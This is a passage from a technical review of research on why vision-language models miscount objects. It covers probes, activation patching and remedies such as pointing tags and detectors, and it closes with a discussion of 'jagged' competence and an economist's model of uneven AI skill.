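Pang and colleagues conclude that the model detects the stones and represents roughly how many there are, but cannot turn that estimate into a number word. Their evidence for the estimate is the comparison task, where the model was right more than 70% of the time with 50 to 99 stones. Its accuracy began to decline partway through that range and was at chance with 100 to 120 stones.

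They also tested whether the model uses the vectors that the probe picks out. On boards with up to 49 stones, which the model always counted correctly, they blocked the language part from using the tokens for one to five stones. With up to three stones blocked, the answer fell by exactly that number almost every time. With five blocked, it did so about three quarters of the time. This is causal evidence, because blocking the tokens changed the answer as predicted. But they ran the test only on these boards, so it doesn't show what happens to the tokens on a board with 75 stones.

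The researchers' code computes the hidden number by adding up the probe's outputs, so a vision gap of zero shows that the model has marked 75 separate stones, but not that it has a total of 75 anywhere. Probes on the later layers were also perfect, but they seem to detect single stones too, because a classifier trained only on boards with up to 49 stones could not output 75 as a total. The model may therefore fail to add up the stones, rather than fail to name a total it already has. The imperfect comparisons are the main evidence against this explanation.

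Pang and colleagues go further and propose that the model has separate number systems for pictures and text, with no link between them. They examined its attention heads, the parts of a layer that control which vectors take in information from which others. In 74% of 6,400 examples, the heads that mattered for counting stones did not overlap with those that mattered for counting characters. But the language part has only four heads. If each task depended on one head picked at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time, so the 74% figure adds little support for separate systems.

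The researchers then tested Qwen3-VL-32B on 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 stones, each aligned with one visual token. The model's accuracy fell on boards with more than five stones and approached zero by 15, while its accuracy at counting characters stayed above 50%. The probe was no longer perfect, but its total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes on the first 40 layers of the language part were more than 99% accurate, and those on the last 20 or so were slightly worse. Most of the error on these boards therefore seems to arise after the encoder.

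However, the two models may fail for different reasons. The small model had never had to name a count above 49 stones, whereas Qwen3-VL has almost certainly seen pictures of 12 objects labeled with the right number. A lack of practice could therefore explain the small model's failure but not Qwen3-VL's. The researchers also ran the blocking test only on the small model.

### When a probe misleads

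Che and colleagues warn that on very simple pictures, a probe can be more than 99% accurate before the model has processed the image, because a black stone that fills a patch is already obvious from the pixels. A successful probe on such pictures shows that the information is still there, but not that the model has used it.

The same problem affects the probes that Fu and colleagues trained on seven models. The probes could read the number of objects from early layers of every vision encoder, and the researchers attribute the differences in accuracy mainly to the language part. A comparison of two versions of InternVL3 supports them. Both use the same type of encoder, but the version with a language part of about 0.5 billion parameters got 15.6% of the pictures right, while the one with about 7 billion got 77.2%. However, the developers trained each version as a whole, so the encoders may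 differ too. Fu and colleagues also trained the probes on dots of a single size, so the probes could have used the total area of the dots instead of their number.

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, suspect the output layer, the last step, which turns a vector into a score for every possible next word. They tested seven models on pictures of one to nine shapes and trained probes on some of the better ones. With the probes, they could recover the correct number just before the output layer, even when the model's answer was wrong. Retraining only that layer, on different shapes from those in the test, raised accuracy by up to 21%.

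Retraining the output layer on counting is more useful than a probe alone, since it changes what the model answers. But an output layer is much like a linear probe, so retraining it this way is close to replacing it with a probe. The improvement confirms that the number was available to the output layer, not that the original layer failed to use a total the model had already computed.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows most clearly that probes can mislead. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer, which has no language part, to count one to ten squares and rectangles perfectly. They then compared probes with activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two pictures, copies some of the vectors from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and checks whether the answer changes.

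In the last layers, probes could read the total from a single object's vector more than 90% of the time, but replacing that vector had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate, but replacing the vector did change the answer. For example, the researchers took a square's vector from a picture with two objects and put it in place of the same square's vector in a picture with only that square. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2.

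So a probe can succeed where the model no longer uses the information and fail where the model does use it. Patching also has limits. When Huang and Chang patched pictures with three or four objects, the answer often moved toward the other picture's number without reaching it, which suggests each vector carried only part of the count.

### Following the count through the layers

Che and colleagues used the same technique on a full vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. They made 100 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair had the same layout except for the number of black dots, such as three in one and five in the other. If replacing some vectors changes the answer from 3 to 5, those vectors must carry the count at that layer.

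Up to about layer 15 of the language part, the count was in the visual tokens. Between layers 15 and 22, it moved to the last token of the prompt. Replacing the visual tokens then had little effect, while replacing the last token had its greatest effect at layer 23. When the researchers converted the model's intermediate vectors directly into words, the correct number began to appear among the ten most likely words between layers 19 and 26, and it ranked first in layers 27 and 28, the last two.

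*Getting to the Point* (2026) reports a similar pattern in several models. Replacing the image's vectors in the early or middle layers changes the answer, but replacing them in the late layers does not.

Only 43 of Qwen2.5-VL's 784 attention heads had a clear effect on the dot counts. Che and colleagues sorted the notable heads into four types. Heads in the first layer mainly pick up colors and shapes. Heads in the middle layers take information from the parts of the image that contain objects and turn it into number words. Later heads pay little attention to the image and combine information already in the text tokens. The fourth type consists of two unusual late heads, one whose output translates to "1" whenever there is any object, and another whose output includes Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" as the number of dots rises.

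This is good causal evidence about the route the count takes, but weaker evidence about where the count goes wrong. A handover between layers 15 and 22 happens when the model counts correctly, and it could pass on a wrong count just as well. To find the error, researchers would need to compare pictures the model counts correctly with similar ones it miscounts, and find the first layer at which a repair changes the answer.

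Che and colleagues then trained the model on 8,000 simple pictures of dots and polygons. They also trained the layers they had identified to direct more attention to the objects, and the important heads to focus more sharply. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 84.8% on realistic generated pictures and from 58.8% to 64.2% on photographs, an average gain of 8.36 points on kinds of pictures that weren't in the training. Scores on three broader tests, which included questions about math and everyday scenes, rose by an average of 1.54 points.

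Ordinary training on the same pictures, without the special treatment of layers and heads, produced a bit more than half of the counting gain. Knowledge of the circuit may account for the rest. Sengupta and colleagues gained at most a few points by redirecting attention without any training. But Che and colleagues' training changed attention weights in every layer, so its success can't show which stage was at fault. It mainly shows that a little training on dots improves a model's counting, and that the improvement carries over to photographs. For the older LLaVA-1.5, though, the gain on photographs was less than one point.

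### Does the model contain the right answer?

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* makes the strongest claim of this kind in its title. El-Shangiti and colleagues tested two small InternVL2 models and two Qwen3-VL models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on pictures of one to nine objects. They trained one set of probes to read the true number from the model's activations, another to read the number the model was about to give, and a third to detect whether that answer would be wrong.

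The probes for the true number reached their best accuracy in earlier layers than the probes for the model's answer. The two also relied on largely different directions (patterns of values) in the activation vectors. The error detectors worked almost perfectly on the InternVL2 models but were less accurate on the Qwen models, which made fewer errors for the detectors to learn from.

The researchers then tested whether these directions affect the answer. Let w_c be the probe's direction for the number c, y the true number and ŷ the model's wrong answer. They pushed the model's vector along w_y − w_ŷ, away from the wrong number and toward the right one. On pictures with varied colors and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. Pushing in random directions did not help, and pushing too hard along w_y − w_ŷ made the model worse.

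This shows that the directions influence the answer, at least in InternVL2-1B, the only model the researchers steered. But they had to know the true number to choose the direction, and a push toward "7" could make a model answer 7 even if it hadn't counted seven objects. A fairer control would be to push toward a wrong number and see whether the answer changes to that number just as easily. If it does, the steering is evidence about how the model chooses number words, not about whether it had counted correctly.

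They also tried a repair that does not require knowing the true number. When the detector flagged an answer, they told the model that it was definitely wrong and asked again. These are some of the results:

| Model and pictures | First answer | Asked again about every picture | Asked again only when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B, varied colors and shapes | 34.6% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| InternVL2-1B, varied colors and shapes | 26.5% | 23.5% | 31.8% |
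| Qwen3-VL-8B, one color, varied shapes | 67.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, varied colors and shapes | 71.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |

The largest gain from flagging was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B. Asking that model again about every picture worked just as well, so the detector only saved computing time. The detector was more useful for InternVL2-1B, which got worse when the researchers questioned all its answers.

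The average gain of 5.3 points could occur even if the models had no hidden correct count. Across all the tests, the models' first answers were right about 55% of the time. If a perfect detector caught every miss and a program then picked at random among the other eight numbers, accuracy would rise by about 5.6 points. Real detectors are not perfect, and the gains for InternVL2-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B in the table are well above what random guessing would give, so a second attempt does help some models. But the evidence that a detector can spot errors is stronger than the evidence that the models had the right answer all along.

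### When vision loses the objects

The evidence for a late failure comes mostly from pictures in which objects are easy to detect because they are separate and on plain backgrounds. Pang and colleagues even aligned the stones with the model's tokens. They acknowledge that in ordinary photographs, a model may miscount because it fails to detect hidden or camouflaged objects.

Some failures start in the encoder. Alghisi and colleagues describe earlier work with pairs of images that look clearly different to people but that CLIP represents in nearly the same way. Many vision-language models built on CLIP answered questions about these images incorrectly. If the encoder's vectors for two images are almost identical, the language model has little chance of telling them apart. Alghisi and colleagues also suggest that a model may count two objects as one when they share an image patch.

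GPT-4o counted objects in partly covered photographs better when Pothiraj and colleagues gave it the coordinates of the visible ones, so part of its error, too, came from finding the objects rather than naming the total.

Other errors are harder to locate. Alghisi and colleagues asked models to count magenta circles, then added other shapes to the same pictures. Average accuracy fell by 14 points when the extra shapes were small red stars, and by 23 points when they were red circles as large as the magenta ones. The magenta circles were just as visible as before. The models may have confused the two kinds of object, as the binding account predicts, or registered both correctly and then included the extra shapes in the total.

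The count probably goes wrong in more than one place. On clean drawings, the open models usually keep enough information to locate every object but lose the number later. In crowded photographs, they may lose some objects first and then make further errors with the rest.

### Why exact totals are hard for a transformer

The later errors may have a mathematical cause. Nearly all these models are transformers, networks built around attention heads. An attention head computes a weighted average, with weights that add up to one. Averages are poorly suited to counting because different counts can produce the same average. For example, "a a b" and "a a b a a b" have the same average, even though the second has twice as many a's.

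*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies what a transformer needs to count how often a token occurs in a sequence. An attention head can look only at the matching tokens, giving each of the c matches a weight of 1/c. The next part of the network then has to turn 1/c back into c. This is easy for small counts, since 1/3 and 1/4 differ by 0.083, but harder for large ones, since 1/50 and 1/51 differ by only 0.0004. The paper proves that the part of the network that does this conversion must grow in proportion to the length of the longest sequence.

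Another method gives each kind of token its own direction, so that the average represents each kind's share of the sequence separately. This is exact as long as the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are kinds of token. When there are at least twice as many kinds as dimensions, these shares interfere with each other, and for some sequences of length n the error is at least proportional to √n.

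Small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch followed this pattern, counting well when there were few kinds of token and steadily worse as the number of kinds grew. Extra layers and heads delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The researchers also tested four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 got much worse on longer sequences, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which had more training on code, math or logic, declined far less.

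These results are about text and only partly apply to images. An encoder that always produces the same number of tokens avoids the first problem, because the share of tokens showing a black stone is enough to work out the number of stones. A picture of identical dots also has very few kinds of object, so the second problem shouldn't matter much. The theory suggests that exact counting should get harder as numbers grow, but it doesn't explain why a model with billions of parameters miscounts seven dots.

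The proofs also assume that the transformer answers in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps can get around this limit, but doesn't always. When Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2 count step by step, it lost its place and added tokens that weren't in the sequence.

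## Do reasoning, pointing and tools repair the count?

Models newer than Gemma 2 can reason at much greater length, mark objects in the picture, or hand part of the work to another program. These remedies change different parts of the process, and the same remedy can improve one model's counting and worsen another's.

### Reasoning before the answer

Jia and colleagues gave their nine models the same pictures twice, once asking for only a number and once asking for a written chain of thought. The chain of thought helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most, raising its exact accuracy on photographs of 8 to 80 objects from 23% to 41%. Grok 4.5 improved from 59% to 77% on photographs of 2 to 10 objects. The two Qwen models got much worse on dots, with the smaller one falling from 52% to 22%. For the other five models, the changes were within the margin of error.

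Several models used hidden reasoning even when answering directly. Grok 4.20 used a median of 1,894 hidden tokens per direct answer, while Claude Sonnet 5 used hidden tokens in only a tenth of its replies. The researchers therefore repeated the direct questions on three models with hidden reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell by 9.4 points overall. It dropped from 58% to 38% on dots but rose from 12% to 19% on the dense photographs. Flash-Lite's accuracy hardly changed.

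Gemini 3.7 Flash, the third model, has no setting that turns reasoning off. At its lowest setting it still used about 500 hidden tokens per answer, as many as before, so nobody knows how well this model, one of the best counters, would count without them.

Written reasoning even reduced this model's counting range, from about 150 dots to about 80. Jia and colleagues read the 30 written replies for pictures with 80 or more dots. In six of them the model tallied the dots row by row, and all six totals were right. In the other 24 it divided the picture into regions, estimated each one and added up the estimates. Those totals were 7.2 too low on average, and only eight were right. Adding up estimates doesn't remove a bias they share. If the estimate for each of ten regions is 0.7 too low, the total is 7 too low. Direct answers stayed accurate at higher counts, probably because the model could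 keep track of its count in hidden text.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Half of the 30 pictures had dots in nearly regular rows, which are easier to tally, so the six perfect replies may have been for easier pictures. The uncertainty intervals for the two ranges also overlap, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 150 dots with or without written reasoning. Still, reasoning clearly needs a procedure that keeps track of individual items, since writing out more guesses doesn't help.

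### Pointing with numbered tags

Children keep track of a count by pointing, and Jia and colleagues gave the models a way to do the same. The model writes the coordinates of the objects it sees. A simple program marks each spot with a tag, made up of a red dot and a numbered box, and sends the picture back with a prompt to check whether every tag is on a separate object and whether any object still lacks one. The model can then add tags, start over or give its answer, with at most six tool calls. The program can't recognize anything, so any mistake about what is in the picture comes from the model.

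The tags also show what kind of mistake it was. The researchers compared them with the known positions of the objects and sorted them as follows:

- An on-target tag matches an object that has no other tag.
- A duplicate is an extra tag on an object that already has one.
- A phantom is a tag with no object near it.
- An object without a tag is an omission.

Flash-Lite correctly tagged 24 of the 25 apples, and a person looking at the tagged picture could find the one it missed.

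The tags mostly failed to improve accuracy. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, four of the nine models did better with them, but only Qwen3-VL-32B improved by more than chance could easily explain, from 66% to 79%. No model reliably improved on the dense photographs. On dots, Flash-Lite rose from 36% to 50%, but four models got reliably worse, and GPT-5 mini fell from 48% to 18%.

The models that lost accuracy were mostly those that pointed badly. On regular arrays of dots, even GPT-5 mini's on-target tags landed a median of 40 pixels from the center of a dot with a radius of 14 pixels. Gemini 3.7 Flash missed the center by about one pixel. Precise pointing is still hard for many models. *MolmoPoint* (2026) lists scores of 95.6% for people and 59.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the counting questions in Point-Bench, a test of pointing.

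Occasionally a model also kept listing coordinates when it should have stopped. On the full set of dot pictures, tagging raised Qwen3-VL-32B's exact accuracy from 61% to 68%, but it also raised the average error from 1.6 to 17.5.

The models rarely corrected their tags after seeing them. Flash-Lite placed a second round of tags in only 17% of its runs. In an early trial, the program and the model used different coordinate scales, so every tag landed too close to the corner of the picture. The model looked at the misplaced tags and gave the same coordinates four times.

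### Does the answer come from the tags?

A model could estimate a total first and then draw that many tags, in which case the tags would not show how it counted. To test this, Jia and colleagues secretly removed one on-target tag after the model's first round and renumbered the rest. A model that relies on its tags should either replace the missing tag or give the lower number, while one that had already fixed its total should repeat it.

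Gemini 3.7 Flash put the missing tag back in 84% of runs, Flash-Lite in 57% and GPT-5 mini in 33%. The two Gemini models gave the number of tags visible at the end in 84% and 87% of runs. The researchers conclude that models that can point do their counting through the tags. But GPT-5 mini also gave the visible number about 80% of the time, so the three differed more in how often they replaced the missing tag than in how often they gave the visible number. Qwen3-VL-8B replaced the missing tag in only about 30% of runs but almost always gave the visible number, reading its answer from the tags without checking them against the picture.

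A second test changed the order of counting, which shouldn't affect the total. The researchers told models to tag the dots in 68 pictures from top left to bottom right, and then in reverse. They ran each order twice because the models' answers vary even when nothing changes.

| Model | Same total when repeating one order | Same total when reversing the order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 86% |
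| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 24% |

For the two weaker models, then, the total depended on where the count began. This was partly because they were less accurate when they tagged the dots in reverse order, with Flash-Lite's accuracy falling from 60% to 47%. To remove that difficulty, the researchers turned the pictures upside down and had the model tag the dots in the normal order, so that it still reached them in reverse. Flash-Lite's accuracy recovered, but its totals for the upside-down and upright pictures disagreed about 10 percentage points more often than its totals from repeated runs did.

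### Training a model to point

Pointing looks much better in models trained to do it. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) had people point at something in a picture, describe it, and then point at every other example of it, which produced 2.3 million sets of points on 223,000 images. The Molmo models trained on this data count by writing a numbered list of coordinates, from the top of the picture to the bottom, before giving the total.

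Deitke and colleagues report that pointing to each object in turn makes the models count more accurately. On PixMo-Count, the source of Jia and colleagues' photographs of 2 to 10 objects, a small Molmo model from 2024 scored 84.8% and GPT-5 scored 67.2%, according to *Molmo2* (2026). But Molmo had been trained on 36,000 similar pictures, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher on CountBench.

*Getting to the Point* tests the effects of instructions and training separately. When the researchers told five open models to list coordinates before answering, all five counted less accurately. They then trained two versions of four of these models on drawings of one to nine objects, one to state the total directly and the other to point to the objects first. They tested both versions on drawings of 10 to 18 objects. For a third score, they ignored the total stated by the pointing version and had a program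 count its points.

| Model | Trained to state the total | Trained to point first | Program counts the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 31% | 19% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32% | 46% | 95% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 30% | 72% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 46% | 97% | 98% |

The smaller Qwen model could find the objects but usually failed to count its own list, a mistake that one line of code corrects. The gains on real photographs were smaller. The models were trained on scenes of up to ten objects and tested on scenes with 11 to 20. They got 2% to 19% of the larger scenes right when they stated the total directly, and 16% to 34% when a program counted their points.

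The locations seem to matter, as well as the extra writing. When the researchers trained the models to write an "X" for each object instead of its coordinates, accuracy on the fuller drawings fell by at least 60 points. Giving the trained models a correct list of coordinates with a black picture lowered accuracy by less than two points, but deleting one coordinate from the list lowered it by more than 81 points. The models were counting the list and ignoring the picture, so they left out any object missing from the list.

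Using instructions alone, Hou and colleagues had models draw a box around each object, give it a unique label and then count. On clean, computer-generated pictures of solids, this helped Claude 4.5 Sonnet a lot and Gemini 2.5 Pro moderately, but not GPT-5. On the FSC-147 photographs, only Gemini improved, and only slightly. Instructions to point seem to work when a model can already locate objects well, which depends on its training and on the picture.

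### Splitting the picture

Models count small groups best, so another remedy is to cut the picture into pieces, count the objects in each piece and add the results. But if a cut goes through an object, the model may count that object twice.

*LVLM-Count* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Ghofrani and Fountoulakis, 2024) divides images in a way designed to avoid cutting through objects. A detector finds likely objects, a second program outlines them, and a path-finding algorithm draws cuts around the outlines. The model then counts the objects in each piece without seeing the outlines. On FSC-147, this reduced average error from 25.6 to 17.9 for GPT-4o and from 30.6 to 20.3 for Gemma 3 27B. Simply counting the outlines gave an average error of 44.1, so the improvement didn't come from the detector alone.

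Jia and colleagues tried a simpler version, with four overlapping pieces and a program that merged nearby points. Flash-Lite's average error on dots fell from 1.2 to 0.8, but its exact accuracy on dense photographs fell from 20.5% to 3%. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, many objects were larger than the overlap, so the model counted them in several pieces, and its average answer was 9.9 when the true average was 6.0.

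Even when the image is cut carefully, the model has to answer zero for a piece with nothing to count. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues found that models sometimes gave another number, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same weakness on HoloCount in 2026.

### Detectors and code

A model can also use a detector to find objects. *GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ran the detector YOLO on each picture and added its findings to the question as text, listing each object's type, rough position and confidence score. Four of five small models improved by 6.2 to 7.5 points, and the fifth got worse. The best model scored 81.3% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get half right. The detector can also miss objects. In the paper's example of five skateboarders, it found all five people, but the list left out two of the skateboards because its confidence in them was too low.

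*Visual Thinking* (Kielar and Chaudhari, 2026) alternates between the model and the detector. The detector, Meta's SAM 3, outlines everything that matches a short phrase. It found nothing for "finger food" in one picture, so the model, Qwen3.5-9B, supplied "corn candy" and "triangular candy", and SAM 3 then found every piece. A program keeps the outlines, merges those that cover the same object and counts the ones it classes as reliable. On PixMo-Count, the resulting count was exact 89.1% of the time, compared with 87.2% for SAM 3 alone and 83.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, which could zoom and crop but not use a detector.

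The language model isn't always responsible for the gain. In aerial photographs of parking lots, the combined system reduced SAM 3's average error from 9.5 cars to 1.5, but cutting each photograph into quarters and running SAM 3 alone reduced it to 1.6. New phrases can also make the count worse. In one picture the model suggested "spiky fruit", which added dragon fruit to the total. The system still depends on words that SAM 3 recognizes. It often confused "sweet apple" with red apples nearby, whereas Claude was almost perfect on that set of fruit pictures.

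Code helps mainly with calculation. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested models on quantities such as the number of possible paths in a diagram. Letting the main model write and run a program raised its accuracy from 63% to 93%. It could already read the diagrams well, but it made mistakes in the long calculations. Counting objects in a photograph requires almost no calculation. Code can add up a list of apples correctly, but it can't recover an apple that the model or a detector missed.

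### Right totals from the wrong objects

Tags, points and outlines let a person check a count object by object, even when they don't make it more accurate. Jia and colleagues conclude that this is the main benefit of their tagging loop, which cost roughly three times as much as a direct answer. When models listed coordinates that were not drawn on the image, their counts were at least as accurate as with tags in 11 of 15 comparisons. But on the dense photographs, Flash-Lite's lists contained 62 phantom entries for every 100 objects, compared with 25 when its tags were drawn on the image.

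Such a check can find errors even when the total is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro first answered 32 for a photograph of 46 logs. After three rounds of tagging it gave the correct answer of 46, but it had missed two logs, tagged one twice and put one tag on nothing. In roughly 6% of the drawings in *Getting to the Point*, Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave the right number of points but at least one point was wrong.

Marks are evidence about an answer only if the answer depends on them. When Jia and colleagues allowed only one tag per call, Gemini 3.7 Flash left 68% of the dots untagged and still gave the right total for 85% of the pictures, so it must have counted some other way. *Forgotten Polygons* (2025) describes a Molmo model that placed ten points when asked to point to the sides of a heptagon, but correctly answered 7 when asked only for the number. The model may have recognized the shape and known how many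 sides a heptagon has.

A count that people can inspect can also be less accurate. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) compares models that state a number with image generators that mark each object in the picture. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stated a number, had an average error of 4.4, compared with 7.3 for the best generator, Nano Banana 2. But the generator made fewer very large errors, and a user can see what it marked.

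Claude Opus 5.5 shows the trade-off within a single model. Kielar and Chaudhari asked it for both a total and a box around every object in the FSC-147 photographs. In crowded scenes it often counted a few patches and estimated the rest from them. Its totals were off by 10.5 on average, compared with 14.8 for the system built on SAM 3, but the number of boxes it drew was off by 30.1. A user who wanted to check its total for a crowded photograph would find no box for many of the objects included in that total.

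## What is uneven competence?

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5's totals and its boxes is an example of uneven, or jagged, competence.

Let r(x) be the probability that a model gets task x right. The model's competence is the function r, and it is uneven when r differs sharply between similar tasks. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time on each of ten similar tasks, while another is always right on seven of them and always wrong on the other three. Both average 70%, but a user who knew which three tasks the second model fails could avoid them and trust it completely on the rest.

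People use the term for three patterns, which need not occur together.

A model can be uneven across skills. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tests. On AIME 2025, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, the model scored 13.2 out of 15 and human contestants averaged 6.24. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% and people averaged 64.2%. The same model gave the exact number for only 42.9% of CountQA questions.

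It matters that these scores all come from one model, because comparing different models can make a mistake look more absurd than it is. AI systems proved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, but Qwen3.5-4B, which miscounted the blister pack, is a small model that had no part in those proofs.

A model can also be uneven across inputs within one skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact total for 96% of Jia and colleagues' pictures of up to 60 dots, but for only 51% of their photographs of 8 to 80 objects. Objects in photographs are harder for everyone to count, which explains part of that gap. LLaVA-Video-7B is a clearer case, because it was right on 95% of the videos with 20 objects and on none of those with 21.

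Finally, a model can succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at ones they find easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat most AIME contestants but, like the other four models tested, answered that a five-legged puma had four legs. A pocket calculator has the same kind of mismatch, since it multiplies long numbers instantly but can't read a word, yet this surprises nobody because its limits are easy to learn.

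### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution has been perfecting perception in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so it seems hard to people only because they are bad at it. *AI: The Great Flood* reprints a later metaphor that contrasts the even potential of computers with an uneven landscape of human competence, where arithmetic lies in the lowlands and hand-eye coordination on the peaks.

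AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers talk about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and the reverse. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those out guarantees a negative relationship between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines. Computer vision was also a standard example of the paradox until deep learning brought rapid progress in object recognition around 2012.

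This objection is a good reason not to forecast what AI will learn next based on what humans find hard, but it doesn't show that the mismatches are imaginary.

The word "jagged" came into use for AI in September 2023, when a paper about an experiment with management consultants described a "jagged technological frontier". Some tasks lay inside the frontier, where AI did them easily, while others that seemed about as difficult lay outside it. On July 25, 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a post, *Jagged Intelligence*, with examples such as models that could solve complex math problems but said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, or counted only two of the three r's in "barrier". Three minutes later, Ethan Mollick, who had worked on the 2023 paper, pointed out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it (O'Toole, *Phrase*, 2026).

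The two phrases differ slightly in meaning. The consultants' paper was about tasks that look similar, while Karpathy was mostly comparing tasks that are hard for people with tasks that are easy for them. His list also included tic-tac-toe, which AI as Normal Technology counts among the tasks that are easy for AI. Both can be right, because a short program plays tic-tac-toe perfectly and a chatbot in 2024 did not.

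By spring 2026 the term had reached the general press. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, suggested that knowing where AI is strong and weak could help economists work out which jobs it will affect.

### A bridge with uneven spans

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) examines how uneven competence harms a user who can't see where the AI system is strong or weak. The model places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the right answers at some scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest of these points on each side. The right answer changes gradually and randomly along the line, so the farther apart two tasks are, the less one answer reveals about the other.

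For a task at x, between known points at a and b, the system's best guess lies on the straight line between the two known answers. Its expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of the gap, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. The average error across the gap is a sixth of its length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the spans between them alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average for the walker is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A walker who considers spans of up to 6 meters safe would wrongly accept the bridge based on the 5-meter average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Long gaps take up more of the line, so a randomly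 chosen task is more likely to fall in one.

The effect is larger when the spans vary more. The walker's average is the ordinary average times 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the spans' standard deviation divided by their average. Here CV is 3/5, so the factor is 1.36. When known points fall completely at random, CV is 1 and the typical task sits in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

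Gans treats scaling, which means improving AI systems with more data and computing power, as adding pylons. The table shows what happens when engineers add a pylon in the middle of every span, or only of the long ones.

| Repeating spans | Average span | Average for the walker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 m | 5 m | 6.8 m |
| 1, 1, 4 and 4 m (new pylon in every span) | 2.5 m | 3.4 m |
| 2, 4 and 4 m (new pylon in long spans only) | 3.3 m | 3.6 m |

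Adding a pylon to every span halves both averages, so the error halves too. But the walker's average is still 1.36 times the ordinary one, and the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long spans. Doubling the density of random points likewise halves every typical distance, including the long ones, so the pattern shrinks without changing shape. Adding pylons only to the long spans reduces the walker's average almost as much, with half as many new pylons. Gans calls this improving regularity, and a developer might do it by collecting data on tasks where a model is known to fail.

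The user can also gain, without any change to the system, by finding out where the pylons are. In Gans's model, the payoff from using the system is 1 − σ²(x)/q, where q is the error at which using it is no better than doing without it. If q is 1 on the original bridge, a user who relies on the system for everything gets an average payoff of −0.13 and would do better not to use it. A user who knows where the pylons are relies on it throughout the short spans and within about 1.2 meters of either end of the long ones. These are only 43% of the tasks, but relying on the system just for them raises the average payoff over all tasks to 0.24.

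This knowledge becomes less valuable as the system improves. With a new pylon in every span, the error never exceeds 1, so a user can rely on the system everywhere and gains nothing from seeing the pylons. If the pylons are placed at random, some long gaps always remain, so the value of knowing about them shrinks but never disappears.

### Are the gaps really random?

Gans's model puts tasks on a line to keep the mathematics simple. Pictures in counting tasks differ in many ways, such as the number of objects, their overlap, their colors and the background, so no single line can put all similar pictures next to each other. Gans argues that the inspection paradox still holds in more dimensions, because known points then divide the space into regions and a random task is more likely to fall in a large one. But extending the error formula requires further assumptions about how answers vary across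 the space.

The assumption of random placement is a bigger problem, because the result that scaling leaves the shape unchanged follows from it. Gans defines scaling as adding more points scattered in the same way. CV falls if developers aim new training data at the gaps, but the longest gaps may hardly shrink if some regions stay sparse however much data developers collect. Gans acknowledges both possibilities and calls random scatter a baseline.

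Uneven competence in counting doesn't look random. Models do best with the small numbers that dominate training captions, and some overuse the round numbers that caption writers favor, so someone who knew the training data could predict part of this pattern.

Users' tasks aren't spread evenly either. People need small numbers much more often than large ones, whereas in the inspection paradox every stretch of the line is equally likely to come up. A typical user may therefore encounter the gaps less often than Gans's walker does, though a warehouse that photographs full shelves all day would encounter them more often.

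Gans's model also assumes that a system makes mistakes because the truth between two known points is unpredictable. This assumption fails for LLaVA-Video-7B's counting. The right answer rises by exactly one with each object, so a system with the right answers for 20 and 30 objects could calculate the answer for 25 exactly. LLaVA-Video-7B's trouble with 21 must come from something other than distance to the nearest known answer.

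### A network that learns only what it needs

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, looked for other causes in a task simple enough to check every step. On each turn, a small network sees four records, each of which adds a weight to one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters. A high total (24 or more) turns a hidden switch on, a low one (12 or less) turns it off, and a neutral one (anything between) leaves it unchanged. The switch determines how likely the next turn's total is to be low, neutral or high, and the network learns to predict those probabilities without being told to add up the slots.

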